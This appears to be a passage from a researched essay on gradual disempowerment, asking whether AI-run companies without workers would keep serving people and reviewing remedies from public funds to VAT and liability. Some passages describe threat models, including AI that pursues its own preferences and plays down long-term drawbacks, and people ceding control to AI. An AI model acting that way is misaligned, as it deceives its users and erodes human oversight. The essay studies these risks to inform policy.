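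Workers also finance companies through their savings and pensions, and companies may stop needing that money too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a theory of when automation starts to pay for its own expansion. As a made-up example, suppose further automation takes an investment of 30 a year and owners save half their income. If the economy produces 100 and workers receive 60, owners earn 40 and save 20, so workers' savings have to supply the other 10. If workers' share falls to 40 per cent, owners earn 60 and can save the whole 30 themselves. The same happens if workers keep their 60 per cent share but output rises to 150. The paper treats this change as separate from the loss of jobs, so companies could stop needing workers' savings while most people still had work.

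Some critics doubt that implicit alignment was ever very strong. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Other researchers dispute this, partly because rich and average Americans usually want the same policies. The American economy depended heavily on ordinary people's work throughout those years, so if the finding is even roughly right, an institution's need for people's work does not give them much say over what it does. It may only give the institution a reason to keep them healthy, trained and reasonably willing to work.

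### Who would own the companies?

A company with no staff would still have owners, and the pessimistic case differs greatly depending on who they are. People might remain owners and customers, a few people might own nearly everything, or companies might own one another.

The automated firm in the worked example makes $350 of profit, gives its buyers $400 of benefit and causes $200 of pollution damage. Suppose that under concentrated ownership, ordinary people can afford only 10 of the 100 units, and the few owners and their companies buy the rest. Suppose also that if companies own one another, they buy everything from one another.

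| Gain or loss to ordinary people | People own and buy widely | A few people own nearly everything | Companies own one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| As buyers | $400 | $40 | $0 |
| As owners | $350 | $0 | $0 |
| As neighbours (pollution) | −$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Total | $550 | −$160 | −$200 |

The firm does the same thing in each column. With a few owners, its net social benefit is still $550, but the owners receive $710 and everyone else is $160 worse off. If companies own one another and buy the output, their accounts show the same profit and purchases, but people receive no benefit and are still exposed to the smoke.

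**People remain owners and customers.** Tom Davidson, a researcher on the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this is possible. If AI systems are property and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly make more AI systems. A government could also tax the wages. People could have AI invest for them as skilfully as it invests for anyone else, so on these assumptions they need not lose their share of the economy to AI systems.

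A company can act against the interests of its own shareholders. As one commenter on Critch's post observed, it can raise its share price by poisoning the town where they live, or by ruining another company whose shares they also hold. Wide ownership could help if owners had a say. If the firm's 1,000 neighbours owned it equally, the $50 filter would cost each of them 5 cents and save them each 20 cents of damage, so they would have good reason to vote for it.

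The law could keep people as the owners of companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses A-corps, which are legal entities with human owners through which AI agents would act. To the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, it replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. It also notes that an owner would not readily let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own aims. At least one person would therefore have a reason to watch each company, though mainly for theft from the owner rather than harm to others.

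Replying to Davidson, Kulveit argued that income from capital is less secure than it looks. Property rights, taxes and benefits all depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Keeping your share of a rapidly changing economy is also difficult. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that earlier elites could see a huge new source of wealth appear and still mostly miss out on it. Suppose you own 1 per cent of every company that exists today, and new companies in which you can't invest grow to make up 90 per cent of the economy. You still own everything you did before, but your share of the whole has fallen to 0.1 per cent. A similar problem already existed in 2025, when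 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, AI systems had no better access to those shares, so this kind of exclusion moves wealth from most people to the few who can invest.

**A few people own nearly everything.** Davidson thinks this is the most plausible result of gradual disempowerment. He guesses that a world where AI is aligned but everybody loses power is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power. Intent alignment would not prevent concentration, since a perfectly obedient AI serves whoever owns it. Christiano's question about shareholders is not an objection to this outcome, because the shareholders would be getting what they wanted.

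The owners could afford to be generous. In an economy that had grown 10,000-fold, sharing out among everyone as much as the world produces today would take 0.01 per cent of output. But the intelligence curse implies that such spending would earn the owners nothing, so it would depend on their goodwill or their fear of everyone else. Companies might still benefit ordinary people greatly, but the owners could withdraw those benefits.

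**Companies own one another.** Kuipers noted that corporations can partly or wholly own each other, which people cannot do. This alone need not take money away from human shareholders. Suppose four companies each earn 100 from their business, each owns 30 per cent of each of the others, and people own the remaining 10 per cent of each. If the companies pay out everything they receive, each takes in 1,000 (100 from its business and 300 from each of the other three), because the same money passes between them many times. Each pays 10 per cent of that, or 100, to its human shareholders, so people receive all 400 that the companies earned from their business.

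The danger is that the managers of the four companies could vote for one another and pay no dividends, because people would have only a tenth of the votes. Delaware has a rule against the simplest version of this. If one company owns most of another, the second can't vote its shares in the first. That rule probably wouldn't apply here, since none of the four owns a majority of any other. If the companies bought the last 10 per cent of shares from people, no person would have a claim on the companies. The two shell companies in Bayern's proposal, each the only member of the other, would reach the same position at once.

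Japan offers a partial precedent. For decades, many large Japanese companies held one another's shares, partly to protect their managers from takeovers. Outside shareholders complained of low dividends, and observers often described the companies as run for their employees instead. Managers who could ignore their owners still needed their staff. If a company could ignore its owners and needed no staff, only customers and the law could still make it serve people.

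Ordinary competition doesn't obviously lead to companies without human owners. Human shareholders would have to sell or give up their claims, and they would want a good price. Davidson makes a similar point about AI systems that own themselves. Competition gives owners a reason to let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision, but they can still keep the money, so it doesn't give them a reason to give up ownership.

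### Would owners still be in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen found Kulveit and colleagues' argument clever but unconvincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that a person would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against them, but that this rarely happens because people don't collude well enough to exploit one another that thoroughly. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude any better. He expects many people to own AI and to keep one another in check, and predicts "checks and balances forever".

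Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't require AI systems to collude, disobey or even misunderstand their instructions. He argues that if everyone has an obedient AI far more capable than they are, anyone who insists on approving its decisions will lose to people who don't, so owners will set their AI systems free to pursue a goal such as making money. Competition between those systems wouldn't protect people, he adds, just as checks and balances among humans don't keep monkeys alive.

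Mowshowitz is right that Cowen answers a different argument. Cowen's remark about the lone individual also overlooks that people who work are useful to others, which is one reason not to ruin them. But Mowshowitz moves quickly from AI that acts without supervision to AI that nobody owns. Owners can profit from work they don't supervise, as investors in a fund do from its trades.

But formal owners can lose control over time. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name. Kings once had a large say in how officials raised the money and could spend it, but they have since lost that power. A reader objected that this was not a quiet drift, because Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another, and later monarchs gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. If AI-run companies had to defeat their owners in a comparable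 struggle, it would look more like the familiar AI takeover scenario than gradual disempowerment.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of others adapting their products. Customers find it profitable to use AI that sometimes pursues its own preferences, and gradually come to think this is fine. They also prefer AI that plays down the long-term drawbacks. People who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. In this scenario, owners do give up part of what they own, because their opinions change along with their incentives.

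What companies would do without human staff depends on whether people's wants stay independent of what companies sell them. Davidson expects human spending to keep culture from becoming harmful, since people won't pay for things that visibly ruin their lives. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what people want. Tobacco companies found willing customers for a harmful product, which is a reason to take his answer seriously.

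Not everyone thinks a loss of human influence would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, compared it with the decline of the aristocracy after the industrial revolution, which few people regret. The comparison is reassuring only up to a point, because aristocrats lost influence to other people, whose gains clearly counted as benefits, and those who ran out of money could get a job. Davidson defends handing over decisions more modestly, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, so an aligned AI might run things better for them than they could.

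He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people would see the early effects, understand them better than anyone can today, and have powerful AI to help. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes how people could lose that chance. They hand decisions to AI because it is faster and more efficient, their own abilities then decline, and resistance becomes steadily harder. A board that had not made a major decision for ten years might still have the legal right to dismiss its AI, but have nobody left who could run the company without it.

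## What could keep companies serving people without needing their work?

A company that no longer needed workers could still have reasons to serve people, but someone would have to make and enforce the rules that created them. Governments could reserve jobs for humans, give citizens shares in companies, tax the output of machines to pay everyone an income, or change companies' legal duties. Workers can defend their interests by refusing to work, but people who live on a dividend or a benefit have to rely on voters, legislators and courts.

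### Keep people needed

Some laws already reserve work for people when a machine could attempt it. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so its stations still employ attendants. Oregon dropped a similar law in 2023 after more than 70 years.

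Laws that require a human to do a job can stay in force long after technology makes the worker unnecessary, but they give some workers much more influence than others. A therapist can refuse a harmful instruction, and the company can replace her only with another licensed therapist. It can replace a pump attendant, or a director who signs whatever an AI proposes, with almost anyone.

Reserving jobs also becomes more wasteful as machines get cheaper. Suppose machines could replace the workers in the worked example for $20, while the workers' time was worth $500 elsewhere. Keeping the workers would cost society $480. If they had no other jobs, it would be better to use the machines and pay the workers their $600 anyway, as long as their free time was worth more than $20 to them. So the best argument for reserving a job is that it gives people influence over the company, which is a reason to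 reserve jobs with real authority.

Critch, who wrote the production web story, proposed in 2024 to protect whole industries instead of particular jobs. He wants to strengthen industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. A hospital company needs living patients who can pay, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep people alive and well, even if robots do all the nursing. Critch, who co-founded a healthcare company, hopes these industries can gain enough from AI in about five years to keep pace with the rest of the economy. By 2024 he was much more pessimistic than he had been in 2021. He saw a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out, on top of a 35 per cent chance that they would die out from losing control of one of the first AGI systems.

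A reader asked how people could maintain such protection without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that he had no model of how they could. He wrote that, almost by definition, people must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive, and that healthcare is one area where they still have some because they are its final customers.

Most of the objection still holds after this reply. Patients are useful customers only if they have money, and without wages that money must come from property or the government. The protected industries could also become a very small part of the economy. If they make up 20 per cent of it and stay the same size while everything else grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 0.25 per cent. Small industries can still have political influence, as farmers do in many rich countries, but farmers have votes and own land.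 Critch's proposal might therefore help people keep power they already have, but it wouldn't replace power they had lost.

### Spread ownership

Alaska shares its oil wealth with its residents. In the 1970s legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million, so voters set up a fund to save part of later royalties. Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal dividend each year.

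Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether the yearly dividend Alaska has paid its residents since 1982 stops people from working. Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so they compared the state with an average of other states, weighted to match Alaska before the payments began. They found no effect on employment, but the share of Alaskans working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Research on lottery winners suggests that the extra income alone should have cut employment by about 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think local spending of the dividend created enough jobs to offset that loss.

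The Alaska study suggests that few people would stop working altogether if they received a dividend. But the average family received only about $3,900 a year, so the study can't show what people would do with enough to live on. If companies needed no workers, it would hardly matter whether people stopped working, so the finding matters more for the years before that, when a dividend would make it easier to turn down a bad job.

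Alaska also shows how easily a legislature can cut a dividend. About 600,000 residents were each due $1,000 in October 2026, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Keithley (2026) estimates in *The Friday column* that the formula in state law would have given them roughly $3,900 each. Keithley campaigns against the cuts, but nobody disputes that legislators pay less than the formula would. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that they could. Alaska has no income tax, so withholding the money works like a tax of about $2,700 on every resident, whatever their income.

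Norway's fund is much larger, worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion) at the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It holds 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies, according to trend's *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (2026). Its investments have earned about two and a half times as much as the state has paid in from oil, based on figures in Norsk Petroleum's *Management of revenues* (2026). Norwegians get public services from it instead of a dividend. The government expects the fund to pay for about 27 per cent of its 2026 budget, under a guideline that ties spending to an expected real return of 3 per cent a year. The fund holds 3.8 million kroner per person, so 3 per cent is about 114,000 kroner each, or roughly $12,000.

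Most countries could not give their people as large a stake in companies as Norwegians have, because there aren't enough companies to own. About one in 1,500 of the world's people is Norwegian, and giving everyone a stake as large as theirs would take about 22 times the value of all listed companies. Equal ownership could support everyone at that level only if companies became far more valuable, which might happen with advanced automation.

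Public owners may also tolerate harm when it is profitable. *Norway Freezes $2.1 Trillion Oil Fund Ethics Rules* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Norway suspended its oil fund's ethics rules, which might have forced the fund to sell its shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. The finance ministry wanted to protect the fund's returns, which pay for about a quarter of the budget. The OECD notes that the budget's reliance on the fund is rising, along with the risk of a sudden fall in the fund's value. Other public owners have given up influence from the start. When the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything.

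A country without oil money could acquire shares through taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz for taxes that give the public ownership of AI companies. If a company gave the state new shares equal to 1 per cent of the total every year, the state would own about 18 per cent after 20 years.

Governments can also give shares directly to citizens. Under an American law passed in July 2025, children born from 2025 to 2028 can each receive $1,000 in an account invested in shares. At a return of 7 per cent a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. But people can sell their shares. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up owning much of the country's industry. A public fund avoids this problem but leaves politicians in charge of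 the money.

Companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond that was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the limit, and the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company instead. That may be a good exchange for the public, but it shows that a company can renegotiate such a promise before it has to pay.

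### Tax and transfer

Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most revenue a wage tax can raise as labour becomes less important. The maximum is s / (1 + εs) of national output, where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. The table assumes that ε is 0.5.

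| Labour share | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

American taxes raise about 25 per cent of output in total. If labour's share of output fell below about 29 per cent, no tax on wages could raise that much. If automation made output many times larger, a government might still have more money than today, but it would have far more people to support.

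Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation from wages to consumption. With a tax that adds 25 per cent to prices, $100,000 of savings buys goods worth $80,000 before tax, the same as if the savings had been taxed once at 20 per cent. The rate is the same whether the owner spends now or later, so the tax does not discourage saving or investing. A tax on investment income does, because it penalises people who wait to spend.

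Consumption taxes can redistribute a great deal if the government pays the revenue out equally. Suppose ten people live in an economy that makes 100 units of consumer goods, and one of them owns everything.

| Tax added to prices | Owner can buy | Each of the other nine can buy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 82 | 2 |
| 100% | 55 | 5 |
| 300% | 32.5 | 7.5 |

As the tax rate rises, everyone's consumption approaches 10. Such high rates would discourage work today, but nobody's work would matter in this economy. The main limits would be tax evasion, the cost of collection and people making things at home to avoid the tax. But even at 300 per cent, the owner would still own every company and decide what each one did.

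Most rich countries already have a system for collecting such a tax, value added tax (VAT). Businesses can reclaim the VAT they pay on supplies, so they have a reason to ask for the receipts that inspectors later check. In the simulation of an automated Britain, companies sent their taxable profits abroad as licence fees. VAT avoids that problem because the fees don't reduce the tax on a sale to a British customer. However, foreign owners would spend most of the money abroad, where Britain couldn't tax it. A country that owned little AI would be taxing the spending of people who had little income.

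If automated companies mostly bought from one another, VAT would raise almost nothing, because businesses reclaim the VAT on their purchases. Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments then tax the AI systems' capital, and they compare setting the rate to deciding how much of a growing stock to harvest. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. Suppose the capital starts at 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. A 4 per cent tax at the end of each year raises 4.8 in the first year and leaves 115.2, while a 15 per cent tax raises 18 but leaves only 102. From the twelfth year on, the lower rate raises more each year. The model assumes that the government could still make the companies pay, which by then might be harder than choosing the right rate.

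They advise against taxing robots or computing power before that stage, because it would discourage useful investment. Sceptics add that a robot is hard to define. But *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that such a tax reduces inequality more if the government spends the revenue on a basic income than if it subsidises labour.

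### Change what companies must do

Legislators could also require directors to serve other people as well as shareholders. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares several countries' laws on this. British directors must consider employees, but only while promoting the company's success for its shareholders. Canadian law allows directors to consider employees' interests but doesn't require it. New Zealand added a similar permission in 2023, and its government has since proposed removing it. India goes furthest, requiring directors to serve employees, the community and the environment as well as the company and its shareholders, but its law doesn't say whose interests come first when they conflict.

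Few people can enforce these duties. South African trade unions can sue on a company's behalf, but employees in most of the other countries can't unless they hold shares. Judges also defer to directors, as an English court did in 2023 when it stopped an environmental group's case over Shell's climate strategy. Even if enforced, a duty to consider employees would have little effect in a company with no employees.

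Directors of a public-benefit corporation must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over that balance, so neighbours who breathe the company's smoke cannot. Shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI did in 2024.

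OpenAI's business became a public-benefit corporation in October 2025 under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated. The terms require its directors to put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding safety questions. They are more promising than ordinary public-benefit status because public officials can enforce them. But officials had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity, which most companies did not.

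Liability can protect people who have no role in the company. If the firm in the worked example must pay for the $200 of damage it causes, the $50 filter is worth buying whether people or machines run the factory. Two recent laws extend liability to harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm on its own. A European directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

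Liability fails if the company can't pay. An automated company that owns $30 of assets and rents everything else could cause $200 of damage and lose only $30. Governments could require such companies to carry insurance, as most already do for drivers, which would give insurers a reason to insist on the filter. Victims would also have to discover who harmed them, and a company without employees would have no whistleblowers to tell them, so inspectors would need the right to examine the records of its AI systems.

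### Could companies move somewhere more lenient?

States compete to attract companies, and recent changes in American law have favoured directors. In March 2025, after several large companies had left or threatened to leave, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner. Two months later, Texas let companies require shareholders to own as much as 3 per cent of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the 3 per cent threshold, which amounts to a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. Both laws are in force. If states can weaken duties owed to shareholders this quickly, duties owed to the general public would probably be even less secure.

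Companies can choose where to register more freely than where to sell. The government of a large market can apply its rules to any company that wants to sell there, as the European Union does with product safety. Automated companies that sold only to one another could ignore the threat of losing those customers, but they would still need land and electricity, and they couldn't quickly move a data centre or a mine abroad. As Shulman argued against Critch, only a few powerful governments would have to agree on the rules.

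The global minimum tax shows that a few large states can reach such agreements, but also that each can demand an exception for its own companies. Dozens of countries have adopted a 15 per cent minimum on the profits of large multinationals, and the first began to apply it in 2024. If a company pays less than that in one country, others can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by undercutting them. But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main parts of the system, under pressure from the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies.

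### Why act before companies stop needing workers?

Workers can win protections now that they might not be able to win later. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. The contract they ratified the following February bars fully automated port equipment until September 2030. If the ports could run without dockworkers by then, another strike would do little to renew the ban.

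Some measures also stop working once labour has lost most of its value. Korinek and Lockwood discuss one that Korinek has studied with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, a tax on technologies that replace workers. The tax would encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. Public shareholdings are cheaper to acquire before AI has raised companies' profits. They are a kind of insurance, since they would earn modest returns if AI progress stalled and large ones if it made wages collapse.

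The argument for waiting is that nobody knows how far automation will go, and a premature ban or badly designed tax could do people a lot of harm. Davidson expects people to see the early effects of disempowerment in time to respond. But widespread job loss is the evidence most likely to persuade them, and it would also reduce their power to act. This is a reason to start with measures that would do little harm if the forecasts were wrong, such as better collection of consumption taxes and a diversified public fund.

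Early action would help only if it lasted, and Alaska's experience suggests that this depends partly on its legal form. Voters wrote the Alaska Permanent Fund into the state constitution in 1976, and legislators can't spend its principal. It has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). But the dividend it pays residents is set by ordinary law, and legislators have cut it repeatedly, even though Alaskans can vote them out and the state still needs people to work.
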